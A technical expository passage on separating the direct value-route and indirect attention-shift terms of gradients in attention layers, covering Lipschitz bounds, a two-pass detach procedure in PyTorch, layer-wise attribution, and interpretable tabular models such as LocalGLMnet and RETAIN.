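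The same three branches appear in backpropagation. In Boué's account, the gradient arriving at a head splits into a value branch and an attention branch, the attention branch splits again into queries and keys, and the results add up at the input. Detaching the attention weights cuts the attention branch before it splits, so it removes both indirect routes.

### When the indirect term is large

The key route contains the deviation $x_j - \bar x_t$ and the query route contains the covariance, so both depend on how much the attended tokens differ. As before, the indirect term is zero when all the attended values are equal, because $W_V$ then maps every deviation to zero.

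Both routes are also zero when one token has all the weight, since that token is then the weighted mean. For two tokens a distance $r$ apart with weights $p$ and $1-p$, the variance along the line between them is $p(1-p)r^2$. Equal weights give $0.25r^2$, while weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give about $0.01r^2$. The indirect term is therefore largest when a query's weight is spread over tokens with very different values, provided the scores change with the input.

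Some heads spread their attention weights more widely than others. *SUS backprop* (Pankov and Harik, 2025) measured this spread in three OPT language models and in Mistral 7B by counting how many of the largest weights a token needs to reach 90 percent of its total attention. Most heads concentrated on relatively few tokens, and a few spread their attention much more widely. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the average spread was largest in the lowest layers and stayed near a tenth of the available tokens through most of the others. The few wide heads raise this average, but a tenth of a long input is still many tokens, so the case in which one token receives all the attention describes many heads poorly. The count does not measure how much the attended tokens differ, which matters just as much for the indirect term.

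Because the score derivative has the attention weight as a factor, a pair of tokens with a tiny weight contributes little to either indirect route unless the attended token's value is very far from the average. The value route has the attention weight as a factor too. Pankov and Harik used this to save computation in a small OPT model. When computing gradients, they randomly skipped pairs with low weights and scaled up the low-weight pairs that remained to keep the average gradient correct. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, they could skip about 99 percent of the gradient flow through attention, and the variance of the gradients rose by only about 1 percent.

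### Why the sensitivity has no upper limit

The norm of a matrix, $\|W\|$, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Since no attention weight exceeds 1, the value route can lengthen a change to one token by a factor of at most $\|W_V\|$ at any one output, for any input. The query route has no such limit, because moving the attended tokens further apart increases their covariance.

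The Lipschitz constant is the standard measure of this worst-case sensitivity. It is the smallest number $K$ such that the distance between two outputs never exceeds $K$ times the distance between their inputs. A function is not Lipschitz if no such number exists, as with the exponential function, whose slope grows without bound. For a differentiable Lipschitz function, the constant equals the largest norm of its Jacobian over all inputs. The norm at a particular input is the local Lipschitz constant there.

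The constant is useful for guarantees. If $K$ is 10 and a prediction can flip only when the output moves by at least 1, then no input change smaller than 0.1 can flip it.

Kim and colleagues prove that standard dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. Their proof sets the token that supplies the query to zero. Its scores are then all zero regardless of the other tokens, so it attends equally to every token. The key route disappears because the query is zero, and the value route contributes only $1/n$ for a sequence of $n$ tokens. The query route is proportional to the unweighted variance of the tokens, which grows without limit as they move apart.

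Three tokens with the values 0, $R$ and $-R$ are enough to show the effect, again with all matrices equal to 1. The query comes from the first token, so every attention weight is one third and the output is 0. The derivative of this output with respect to the first token is $1/3 + 2R^2/3$, which is 1 for $R = 1$, 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$. For $R = 10$, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 raises the output from 0 to 0.669.

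The slope can only stay this steep over a very small range. The output is an average of the tokens, so it has to stay between them, and for $R = 100$ a slope of 6,667 would carry it past the largest token after a change of only 0.015. Instead, the weight quickly moves to one token and the output levels off. The unbounded derivative therefore describes a very rapid switch and is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes.

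Tokens in the same sequence can also differ widely in sensitivity. If the query comes from the token with value 10 instead, its score for itself is 100 and its scores for the others are 0 and −100. It therefore receives almost all the attention weight, and the derivative of its output with respect to its own input is 1, almost entirely through the value route.

Castin and colleagues show that this second case is typical when tokens are very large. If each query has a single highest-scoring token, multiplying all the tokens by $R$ multiplies the gaps between scores by $R^2$, so the other tokens' weights shrink exponentially. The squared distances in the covariance grow only like $R^2$, so the indirect term goes to zero. The exceptions are ties, as in the proof by Kim and colleagues, where a zero query scores every token equally. Exact ties almost never occur by chance. Castin and colleagues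 nevertheless call this limit an oversimplification of real attention, which usually gives noticeable weight to more than one token.

Adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not restore a Lipschitz constant in general, because some other token vector usually makes the query zero. Kim and colleagues instead propose using the negative squared distance between query and key as the score, with the same matrix for both. Distant tokens then get exponentially little weight, which keeps the weighted spread small. In suitably scaled coordinates, the total variance is at most $\log n$ for sequences of three or more tokens, no matter how large the tokens are. With different matrices, the keys could all move away from a query while staying equally far from it, and the sensitivity would again have no limit.

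They tested the alternative on character-level language modelling with a fixed learning rate. Ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while the distance-based version trained stably up to 18 layers, the most that fitted on their hardware. The best test losses were close, at 1.017 and 1.008. The models were small, and a carefully tuned learning-rate schedule also lets ordinary attention train at greater depth. The experiment supports a link between large derivatives and unstable training, but it does not isolate the query route as the cause.

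### Limits for bounded inputs

Transformers normally rescale token vectors before or after each attention layer, so the inputs to attention cannot become arbitrarily large. Castin and colleagues therefore ask how sensitive attention can be when no token is longer than some radius $R$. They treat all $n$ outputs as one long vector, and likewise all $n$ inputs. Write $A = W_K^\top W_Q/\sqrt d$ for the matrix that determines the scores. Their proof gives

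$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\le\; \sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\,n + \|A\|^2R^4\,n + \|A\|^2R^4\,}.$$

The theorem in the main text has a looser version, with $4n+1$ where the proof gives $n+1$.

The three terms under the root come from the value, key and query routes, in that order. Only the first two grow with the length of the sequence, because a token's value and key can affect the outputs at all $n$ positions, while its query affects only its own output. The key and query terms, which are the indirect ones, contain $R^4$ because the scores multiply two tokens together and then multiply a third. Differentiating with respect to one token leaves a factor of $R^2$, which is then squared. The value term does not depend on $R$.

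The limit grows like $\sqrt n$, and Castin and colleagues prove that this rate is the best possible for any practical sequence length. Their example places one token at one point and the other $n-1$ at another, chosen so that the large group attends almost entirely to the single token. A change to that token then changes the group's $n-1$ outputs equally, so their combined change is $\sqrt{n-1}$ times as long as the change in one output. The proof needs only the value route, so the direct term alone can produce the full $\sqrt n$ growth when one token receives attention from all the others, even though $\|W_V\|$ limits the direct term at each output.

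For extremely long sequences, the $\sqrt n$ limit becomes too loose, and a different limit applies, which grows exponentially with $R^2$ but does not depend on length. Castin and colleagues estimate that for the language models BERT and GPT-2, this happens only at lengths far beyond any realistic input.

Castin and colleagues also measured local Lipschitz constants on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, the constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, so going from 10 to 100 tokens multiplied it by about 1.8. On inputs built to imitate the worst case, it grew like $\sqrt n$, which would multiply it by about 3.2. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew even faster. They attribute this to the model's learned position vectors, which make the size of the tokens depend on the length of the passage, so that $R$ and $n$ change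 together. These measurements cover the whole Jacobian and do not separate the three routes, so they do not show how much of the growth on real text comes from shifts in attention.

### Later bounds

The basic result still holds. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes dot-product attention as Lipschitz near any given input but not over all inputs. Work since the original result mostly gives tighter Lipschitz constants or relates them to the attention weights.

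*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2. Two tokens with equal weights reach this limit, because raising one score and lowering the other by the same small amount changes each weight by half that amount. The unlimited sensitivity therefore comes from the products before and after softmax, which compute the scores from the tokens and multiply the values by the weights, rather than from softmax itself. The paper uses its result to halve an earlier upper bound on the sensitivity of a variant of attention that rescales every query and key to length 1.

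*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) gives a limit in which softmax has a constant of $e^{\delta}/L$ for $L$ tokens, where $\delta$ bounds the dispersion of the scores for one query. When the scores are all equal, $\delta$ is zero and the constant is only $1/L$. The query route can still be large under uniform attention, because a change in the query moves all $L$ scores at once and the many small shifts in weight add up. The paper limits the tokens to length 1, which also keeps the covariance small.

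*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses the attention weights at a given input to bound the norm of the attention Jacobian there. In experiments with vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens, the distribution of these weights strongly affected the local Lipschitz constant. Adding a training penalty to control this distribution significantly lowered the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

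## Computing the split in a network with many layers

A model with dozens of attention layers has too many routes from input to output for anyone to write out its derivative by hand. Libraries such as PyTorch record each step of the forward computation, then run a backward pass that works from the output to the inputs, multiplying slopes along the way. Two backward passes are enough to split the gradient.

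### The two-pass procedure

The analyst first chooses a single number as the output. A language model produces many logits, so when Arras and colleagues tested attribution methods on subject-verb agreement, they explained the difference between the logit for the predicted verb number (singular or plural) and the logit for the opposite number. Explaining a whole output vector takes much more computation, because each coordinate needs its own backward pass. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed full Jacobians for several open language models. In Llama 3.2 3B, where a token's vector has 3,072 coordinates, the Jacobian contains a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix for every input token.

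The features are usually the token vectors that enter the first layer. If the feature is a direction inside the network, say after layer 10, the backward passes stop there, and only the attention weights in later layers can contribute to the indirect term.

An ordinary backward pass gives the total gradient. A second forward and backward pass on the same input, with attention frozen, gives the direct term. Subtracting the direct term from the total leaves the indirect term.

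```python
def attend(q, k, v, freeze):
    if freeze:
        q, k = q.detach(), k.detach()
    return attention(q, k, v)          # may be a fused kernel

x = embed(tokens).detach().requires_grad_()

total    = grad(score(model(x, freeze=False)), x)
direct   = grad(score(model(x, freeze=True)),  x)
indirect = total - direct
```

Here `score` picks out the chosen number, and `model` passes the `freeze` flag to every attention layer.

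The code detaches the queries and keys instead of the attention weights, which has the same effect. The weights depend on the input only through the queries and keys, so either choice leaves only the value route for the gradient. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, block the gradient through the softmax, queries and keys for this purpose. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) uses the resulting value-only derivative to approximate the full one.

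Many models use a fused attention kernel, a program that computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted average in one step. The kernel processes the weights in small blocks and never stores the full matrix, so the programmer can't detach the weights. The programmer can instead detach the queries and keys, which the kernel takes as inputs separate from the values. Some models compute keys and values from a shared vector. In those models, the programmer has to detach the computed keys, because detaching the shared vector would also block the gradient through the values.

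The procedure takes two forward and two backward passes, however many layers or features the model has. Neither term requires gradients for the trained parameters, so the analyst can switch those off to save time. Using the library's backward pass also tends to be faster than coding a separate rule for each layer. Arras and colleagues timed both approaches for AttnLRP, an attribution method that also sends credit through the attention weights. Modifying the gradients in the library's backward pass was almost twice as fast on a small BERT model and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B.

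### Two layers in full

Let $h_0$ hold the vectors of all the input tokens and $h_l$ the vectors after layer $l$. Let $D_l$ be the derivative of $h_l$ with respect to $h_{l-1}$ with the attention weights of layer $l$ held fixed, and let $I_l$ be the rest of that layer's derivative. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive layers, with later layers on the left. For two layers,

$$(D_2 + I_2)(D_1 + I_1) = D_2D_1 + D_2I_1 + I_2D_1 + I_2I_1.$$

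In $D_2D_1$, the change passes through both layers with attention weights fixed. In $D_2I_1$, it shifts attention in layer 1, and the result passes through layer 2 with fixed weights. In $I_2D_1$, it passes through layer 1 with fixed weights and then shifts attention in layer 2. In $I_2I_1$, it shifts attention in layer 1, and the resulting change in that layer's output shifts attention in layer 2.

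The frozen pass computes $D_2D_1$, and subtracting this from the full gradient gives the sum of the other three products. Each extra layer doubles the number of products, so a model with 32 layers has more than four billion, and only one of them contains no attention change.

The matrices have to cover all tokens together, because frozen attention still moves information between tokens. *DifFRACT* (2026) relies on this movement to trace influence in image generators that process text and image tokens in separate streams joined by attention. A backward pass from an image token reaches the text tokens through their values after one layer of frozen attention.

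For a numerical case, take the self-attention head from the earlier example, with all matrices equal to 1, and stack two copies of it without residual connections. The input tokens are again 2, 1 and 0, and the output is the middle token's result after the second layer, 1.641. The derivative with respect to the token 0 has these parts:

| Product | Attention changes in | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
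| $D_2D_1$ | neither layer | 0.085 |
| $D_2I_1$ | layer 1 | 0.012 |
| $I_2D_1$ | layer 2 | −0.039 |
| $I_2I_1$ | both layers | −0.109 |
| Total | | −0.051 |

The largest part comes from attention changes in both layers. When the token rises above 0, its query in layer 1 puts more attention on the larger tokens, so its output from that layer rises, which raises its score in layer 2. Its value in layer 2 is 1, below the average of 1.641, so the extra attention lowers the output. The direct term has the wrong sign for the running model, as it did with a single layer.

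### Assigning the indirect term to layers

Researchers often want to know which layers produce the indirect term. Writing $T_l = D_l + I_l$ for the full derivative of layer $l$, we can divide the remainder into one summand per layer:

$$T_L \cdots T_1 - D_L \cdots D_1 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} D_L \cdots D_{l+1}\; I_l\; T_{l-1} \cdots T_1.$$

This is a telescoping sum: neighbouring terms cancel, leaving only the two products on the left. It can be computed by freezing attention in the last layer, then in the last two, and so on down to the first. Each newly frozen layer removes one summand from the gradient, so a model with $L$ layers needs $L + 1$ backward passes.

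The formula assigns each product to the last layer in which attention changes. Freezing layers from the input upwards assigns it to the earliest such layer instead:

$$T_L \cdots T_1 - D_L \cdots D_1 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} T_L \cdots T_{l+1}\; I_l\; D_{l-1} \cdots D_1.$$

Both formulas are exact, but they can divide the indirect term very differently between layers. The indirect term in the example is −0.136. Freezing from the output down assigns 0.012 to layer 1 and −0.148 to layer 2, so layer 1 appears to push the output slightly up. Freezing from the input up assigns −0.096 to layer 1 and −0.039 to layer 2, which makes layer 1 responsible for about 70 percent of the indirect term. The two results differ only in which layer they assign $I_2I_1$ to. Averaging them splits that product equally, but the derivative doesn't require an equal split. Anyone claiming that attention changes matter most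 in certain layers therefore needs to state the order or report the shared products separately.

### The contribution through each weight

A small change to the frozen pass also gives the part of the indirect term that runs through each attention weight. The programmer replaces each weight with a detached copy and requests the gradient with respect to that copy. The backward pass that computes the direct term then also computes $\partial y/\partial a$ for every weight $a$, with all the other weights held fixed.

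The other factor is the rate at which each weight changes when the feature changes. Forward-mode differentiation, which carries slopes from the input towards the output, computes this rate for all the weights in one pass, provided that attention is free to change. Multiplying the two factors gives the contribution through each weight:

$$\text{indirect term for } x_j = \sum_{\text{weights } a} \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{other weights fixed}} \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j}.$$

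If the feature is a vector, forward mode needs one pass for each direction the analyst wants to change it in. A backward pass starting at one chosen weight takes less computation than forward mode when the analyst wants that weight's contribution to every feature.

In a model with several layers, the contributions don't sum to the indirect term if $\partial y/\partial a$ comes from the ordinary backward pass. The ordinary derivative with respect to a layer-1 weight includes the effect of the attention changes that the weight causes in layer 2, and the contributions through the layer-2 weights include the same effect. In the two-layer example, this counts $I_2I_1$ twice and gives −0.245 instead of −0.136.

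This calculation needs the full attention matrices, so it cannot use a fused kernel that never stores them. For an input of 2,000 tokens, each head in each layer has a matrix of four million entries, although about half of them are zero in a language model that attends only to earlier tokens.

### Normalisation and activation gates

Transformers also compute other multipliers from their inputs. Normalisation layers divide each token's vector by a measure of its size, and activation functions such as GELU multiply each number by a gate between 0 and 1. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, treat all of these alike in an attribution method for vision transformers. They write a layer as an input-dependent linear map $L(X)$ applied to the input $X$, plus a constant bias $B$:

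$$F(X) = L(X)(X) + B.$$

The product rule then gives the layer's derivative as

$$D_XF = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{\big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}.$$

The effective transformation is the linear map that the layer applies to a given input. Operator variation comes from changes in that map. For an attention layer alone, the effective transformation and operator variation are the direct and indirect terms, respectively.

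The map takes one of two forms. In $W_t(X)\,X\,W_d$, a matrix computed from the input mixes or rescales the tokens, and a fixed matrix transforms their coordinates. The form $\Phi(X)\odot X$ multiplies each entry of $X$ by its own gate, the matching entry of $\Phi(X)$.

| Component | Multiplier that depends on the input | Fixed part |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | attention weights | value and output matrices |
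| Layer normalisation | 1 divided by each token's standard deviation | subtraction of the mean |
| GELU or Swish | a gate for each number | none |
| Fully connected layer | none | trained matrix |

A residual connection adds the identity matrix to the effective transformation. For a whole network, Wróbel and colleagues multiply the effective transformations of all the layers and drop every product that contains operator variation. They compute this in one backward pass by giving each layer two copies of its input, one ordinary and one detached. The layer transforms the ordinary copy and computes the multipliers from the detached one.

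They drop operator variation because it can be very large even when the map hardly changes. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by $1 + 0.001\sin(1000x)$. The multiplier never differs from 1 by more than 0.1 percent, but near $x = 5$ the operator variation swings between −5 and 5.

Freezing every multiplier makes no difference for ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Its gate is constant at 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the gate's slope is already zero. At exactly zero the derivative does not exist, and libraries use a convention. Satkiewicz and colleagues note that max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several numbers, behaves the same way.

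GELU multiplies $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Freezing this gate gives a slope of $\Phi(x)$. But the gate changes smoothly with $x$, so the full slope is $\Phi(x) + x\,\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. At $x = 1$ the frozen slope is 0.841 and the full slope is 1.083. At $x = -1$ they are 0.159 and −0.083, with opposite signs. This extra freezing can therefore have very different effects on two models with the same attention but different activation functions.

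Some activation layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so the programmer has to choose which one to freeze. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, which multiplies $\text{Swish}(Wx)$ by $Zx$, where $W$ and $Z$ are trained matrices. Golden freezes the whole Swish factor. Freezing only the gate inside Swish would leave a product of two linear functions, whose gradient times the input would equal twice the layer's output.

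*How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, a documentation page for the attribution library LXT, computes the gate of SiLU, another smooth activation, by dividing the function's output by its input plus a tiny constant. This works almost everywhere, but at an input of exactly zero it gives a slope of 0 instead of the gate's value, 0.5. Computing the gate directly and detaching it avoids this error.

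Freezing everything provides a way to check the code. If the model has no bias terms, multiplying the resulting matrices by the inputs reproduces the output. Golden tested this on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and found relative errors of about one in a million at 32-bit precision and one in a thousand at 16-bit. The ordinary Jacobian failed the test. Freezing attention alone would generally fail too, because doubling a vector before normalisation doesn't change the result, so the gradient of that step times its input is zero. In a model with biases, the reconstruction differs from the output by the amount the biases contribute. Golden also points out that the match holds only at the input for which the matrices were computed, so it doesn't show how the model responds to a change in that input.

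*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise freezes normalisation, attention and the nonlinear parts of the feed-forward blocks to trace how internal features influence one another. Its gradients are not direct terms in the sense used for attention, so subtracting them from the total gradient would give more than the indirect term. An analyst can separate the effects with a third pass that freezes only attention. The total gradient minus the attention-frozen gradient is the indirect term. The attention-frozen gradient minus the fully frozen one is the effect of changes in normalisation and gates while attention stays fixed. Freezing normalisation and gates before attention would generally divide the total differently, for the same reason that the order of the layers matters.

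### Checking the implementation

Detaching should leave the model's output unchanged except for rounding. A larger difference usually means that the frozen version computes something else, for example because the programmer left out an attention mask. But this check cannot detect a missing detach, which doesn't change the output. If a library silently falls back on its standard attention code, the "frozen" pass returns the total gradient and the indirect term comes out as zero. Checking that the trained query and key matrices receive no gradient in the frozen pass catches this error. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives an idea of how much such a fallback can matter. On a vision transformer, replacing a value-only rule with the full gradient through attention lowered the attributions' object-localization score from 0.711 to 0.624.

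The analyst can check the gradients with finite differences. For the total gradient, the analyst moves a feature slightly up and slightly down, reruns the model each time, and divides the change in output by the change in input. For the direct term, the analyst does the same but uses the attention weights saved from the original run at every layer. The first estimate minus the second should match the indirect term. In the two-layer example, raising the last token from 0 to 0.01 lowers the output from 1.6408 to 1.6403, a slope of −0.050 against the computed −0.051. With the saved weights, the output rises by 0.00085, which matches the direct term of 0.085. The match for the direct term is exact for a step of any size, because two attention layers with fixed weights are linear. In a model with GELU or normalisation, the step has to be small, and 64-bit precision helps keep rounding errors smaller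 than the change being measured.

For each query, in every head and layer, the derivatives of the output with respect to that query's attention scores should sum to zero. This can be checked without reruns. If the sum is not zero, the code for the softmax or its gradient is probably wrong, unless the model adds an extra constant to the softmax denominator. With that constant, raising all the scores by the same amount changes the attention weights.

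Some errors pass several of these checks or arise only when the analyst interprets the result:

- Detaching the values does not give the indirect term of a deep model. It works for one layer without a residual connection, but in the two-layer example it leaves only $I_2I_1$, which is −0.109 instead of −0.136.
- Detaching a layer's entire input cuts the value route along with the queries and keys. If the residual connection uses the same detached copy, no gradient reaches the earlier layers.
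- Models that generate text often store the keys and values of earlier tokens to save time. If the model computed them without recording gradients, the direct terms of those tokens are missing too.
- The softmax that turns logits into token probabilities is separate from attention. Freezing it when the chosen output is a probability removes part of $f$ from both terms.
- AttnLRP detaches half of the product of weight and value, so that each factor receives half of the credit. For the attention product alone, this gives half of the total gradient, which is not the direct term.
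- The lengths of gradient vectors do not subtract. If the total gradient and the direct term both have length 1 but point in opposite directions, the indirect term has length 2, not 0.
- At 16-bit precision, the difference between two nearly equal gradients may consist mostly of rounding error. Using the same attention code for both passes reduces this error, and higher precision reduces it further.

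## Models that give each input feature its own weight

A transformer needs two backward passes to separate the direct and indirect terms because many layers lie between each token and the output. Some models for tabular data have a much simpler last step. A network takes a whole row as input and computes a coefficient for each feature (a column, such as a driver's age). The model then multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds the results. The coefficient is the direct term, so an analyst can read it from the model. Several designers of such models offer it as an explanation of the prediction.

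### What a coefficient in LocalGLMnet leaves out

A generalized linear model, a standard tool of insurers and statisticians, multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds the products to an intercept and converts the sum into a predicted average. Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, keep this form but let a neural network compute the coefficients from the features:

$$g(\mu(x)) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j(x)\,x_j.$$

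Here $\mu$ is the predicted average, $\beta_0$ is a trained constant and $g$ is the link function, which sets the scale on which the terms add up. For counts of insurance claims, $g$ is the logarithm.

Write $\eta(x)$ for the right-hand side. The coefficient $\beta_j(x)$ takes the place of the attention weight, although it can be negative and the coefficients need not sum to one. The general formula for the split becomes

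$$\frac{\partial \eta}{\partial x_j} = \underbrace{\beta_j(x)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_k x_k\,\frac{\partial \beta_k}{\partial x_j}}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

In an ordinary generalized linear model the coefficients are constant, so the indirect term is zero and $\beta_j$ is the effect of raising $x_j$ by one unit. Richman and Wüthrich interpret their model's coefficients the same way, arguing that smooth coefficients are nearly constant in a small neighbourhood of any row. But this does not make the indirect term small compared with the direct one, because the change in $x_j$ and the resulting change in the coefficients both move the output by amounts proportional to the step in $x_j$.

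Their synthetic example allows a comparison with known slopes. They generated 100,000 rows for training and another 100,000 for testing, with eight normally distributed features and the average outcome

$$\mu(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac14 x_2^2 + \tfrac12 |x_3|\sin(2x_3) + \tfrac12 x_4x_5 + \tfrac18 x_5^2x_6,$$

to which they added random noise with a variance of 1. The features $x_7$ and $x_8$ have no effect, although $x_8$ has a correlation of 0.5 with $x_2$. On the test rows the mean squared error was 1.005 for LocalGLMnet, 0.996 for the true function and 1.527 for an ordinary linear model, so the network came very close to the true function.

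The term $-\tfrac14 x_2^2$ is the feature $x_2$ times the coefficient $-\tfrac14 x_2$. At $x_2 = 2$ the coefficient is −0.5 but the slope of the function is −1, and the other half of the slope comes from the own-weight change. The gap between coefficient and slope can be wider for $x_3$. Its coefficient follows a sine curve and passes through zero at $x_3 \approx 1.57$, where the output falls by 1.57 per unit of $x_3$. Anyone who treated the coefficient as the effect would wrongly conclude that $x_3$ does not matter there.

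To decide which features to drop, Richman and Wüthrich compare each feature's coefficients with those of a control feature that has no effect, which was $x_7$ in the synthetic data. The coefficients of $x_7$ varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.046, which gave an acceptance range of about ±0.15 at their significance level of 0.1 percent. Only the coefficients of $x_8$ stayed inside that range. But a feature with a coefficient near zero may still alter the coefficients of other features, so they advise refitting the model without it and checking that the test error hardly changes. Refitting accounts for the indirect term, which the comparison of coefficients leaves out. Their measure of a variable's importance, the average size of its coefficient over all rows, also uses only the direct term.

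### Detecting interactions from the coefficients' gradients

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Richman and Wüthrich look for interactions in the derivatives $\partial\beta_j/\partial x_k$ of the trained coefficients. If $\beta_j$ doesn't depend on any feature, $x_j$ has a linear effect. If it depends only on $x_j$, the effect is curved but involves no other feature. If it depends on another feature $x_k$, that suggests an interaction. They compute these derivatives for every row and fit a smooth curve to each derivative as a function of $x_j$.

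In the synthetic data, the curves mostly matched the true function. All derivatives of $\beta_1$ were close to zero. $\beta_2$ varied only with $x_2$, at a roughly constant rate, as a quadratic term requires, and $\beta_3$ varied only with $x_3$. $\beta_4$ varied with $x_5$, and $\beta_5$ varied with $x_4$ and $x_6$. However, $\beta_6$ did not vary significantly with any feature, even though $x_6$ interacts with $x_5$ in the true function. Richman and Wüthrich explain that the model can assign the term $\tfrac18x_5^2x_6$ to either feature or divide it between them.

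These derivatives also appear in the indirect term. Richman and Wüthrich group them by coefficient, to see which features change $\beta_j$. The indirect term for $x_j$ groups them by feature. It multiplies each coefficient's derivative with respect to $x_j$ by the feature that coefficient belongs to, and adds up the products. The grouping matters for a feature such as $x_6$. If the model assigns the whole of $\tfrac18x_5^2x_6$ to $x_5$, the coefficient of $x_6$ is always zero, yet raising $x_6$ still raises the output at the rate $\tfrac18x_5^2$. This effect appears only in the derivative of $\beta_5$ with respect to $x_6$.

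The real-data example uses claims on French motor liability insurance, with about 610,000 policies for training and 68,000 for testing. The features include the driver's age, the vehicle's age, the local population density and the bonus-malus level, a rating that starts at 100 for new drivers and falls with each accident-free year. Two columns of random numbers serve as controls.

LocalGLMnet predicted slightly worse than an ordinary network. Its loss on the test policies (Poisson deviance, in units of 0.01) was 23.945, compared with 23.873 for the ordinary network and 25.445 for a model that ignores all features, so it achieved about 95 percent of the ordinary network's improvement over that model. The test against the controls did not clearly show whether to keep the area code and the vehicle's power. Richman and Wüthrich dropped both, partly because population density almost fully determines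 the area code, and the loss fell to 23.912 after refitting.

The strongest interaction was between the bonus-malus level and the driver's age. Richman and Wüthrich connect it to the rating rules, under which only drivers with many accident-free years can reach the lowest level. The evidence for the interaction comes from the derivatives. The rules alone don't show an interaction, because they explain why the two features are correlated, and correlated features need not interact. Richman and Wüthrich also found that a high bonus-malus level raised the prediction more where population density was low.

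The link function is the logarithm, so all these effects are on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the expected number of claims is the slope of $\eta$ multiplied by the expected number. The expected number multiplies both the direct and indirect terms, so it does not change their proportions.

### Contributions with the weights held fixed

A model for medical records applies the same idea to a sequence of visits. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predict heart failure from the diagnosis, medication and procedure codes in the records of about 264,000 patients. Let $x_{j,k}$ be 1 if code $k$ appears in visit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The model turns each visit into a vector $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$ and computes two kinds of attention weight. A single number $\alpha_j$ weights the whole visit, and a vector $b_j$ weights each coordinate of $v_j$ separately. The prediction comes from the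 weighted sum

$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(b_j \odot v_j),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate. A trained matrix $W$ then converts $c$ into a raw score for each possible label.

To explain a prediction, Choi and colleagues hold both kinds of weight fixed, "as the attention of doctors". With the weights fixed, the score is linear in the codes, and the contribution of code $k$ in visit $j$ is

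$$\omega = \alpha_j\,W\big(b_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\,x_{j,k},$$

where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column of the matrix that belongs to the code. This is Gradient × Input with frozen attention. The contributions add up to the raw score, apart from a constant, so conservation holds on that scale but not for the probability that the model computes from it.

The formula leaves out a code's effect on the weights, which can be large in this model. Two recurrent networks compute the weights by reading the visits from latest to earliest, so a code in the latest visit can change the weights of that visit and every earlier one. Suppose a recent diagnosis of diabetes makes the model give more weight to an old diagnosis of kidney disease, and the predicted risk rises. The formula counts this rise entirely in the contribution of the kidney disease, so it does not predict how the risk would change without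 the diabetes diagnosis.

### Networks that write a linear model for each row

Later designs also let the intercept vary between rows. This intercept acts as the coefficient of an extra feature that always equals 1, so its derivative with respect to $x_j$ is part of the indirect term.

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (2024), train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another model's parameters. For each row $x$, it generates the coefficients $w(x)$ and the intercept $w_0(x)$ of a linear model, which makes the prediction. Across 35 classification datasets, they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this method and an ordinary network of the same design.

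Kadra and colleagues define a feature's impact as the change in the output when they set the feature to zero while keeping the coefficients generated for the original row. In a linear model this change is exactly $w_m x_m$. If they ran the hypernetwork again on the altered row, it could generate different coefficients, and the change in the output could be quite different.

One of their experiments shows roughly how much the coefficients vary. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the full model classified every point correctly. They then applied the linear model generated for each point to that point's neighbours. Its accuracy was 84 percent with 10 neighbours from each class and 77 percent with 200. Since the full model made no errors, these errors all came from holding the coefficients and intercept fixed. They present the result as evidence that the linear models are accurate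 locally, but it also means about one in six of the nearest neighbours needed different coefficients.

The coefficients can also come from a fitting procedure. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance to predict from labelled example rows. The method first fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions on the whole dataset. For each new row, it then finds the 400 training rows that the foundation model represents most similarly and fits a second linear model to the first one's errors on those rows. The final prediction is the sum of the two linear models' outputs. Over 386 evaluations, the method was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model.

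A feature's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from the training average. Eisenberg and colleagues state that these contributions omit the feature's influence on which rows the method retrieves and which coefficients it fits. They add that a prediction can depend on a feature even when its coefficient is zero.

A faster variant of their method demonstrates this. It fits a set of linear models in advance and blends them according to their similarity to the new row. In 43.8 percent of the real-data cases they examined, every blended coefficient for the predicted class was zero. The features could still change the prediction, but only by changing which models were chosen and how their intercepts were blended, so the whole response was indirect. On one benchmark of 69 datasets, this variant was 85.5 percent accurate, compared with 85.6 percent for the main method.

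In the main method, even the total gradient misses some effects of changing the row. When a small change to the row replaces one of the 400 retrieved rows with another, the fitted coefficients can jump, and the gradient describes only the smooth changes between such jumps.

### Training the indirect term to be small

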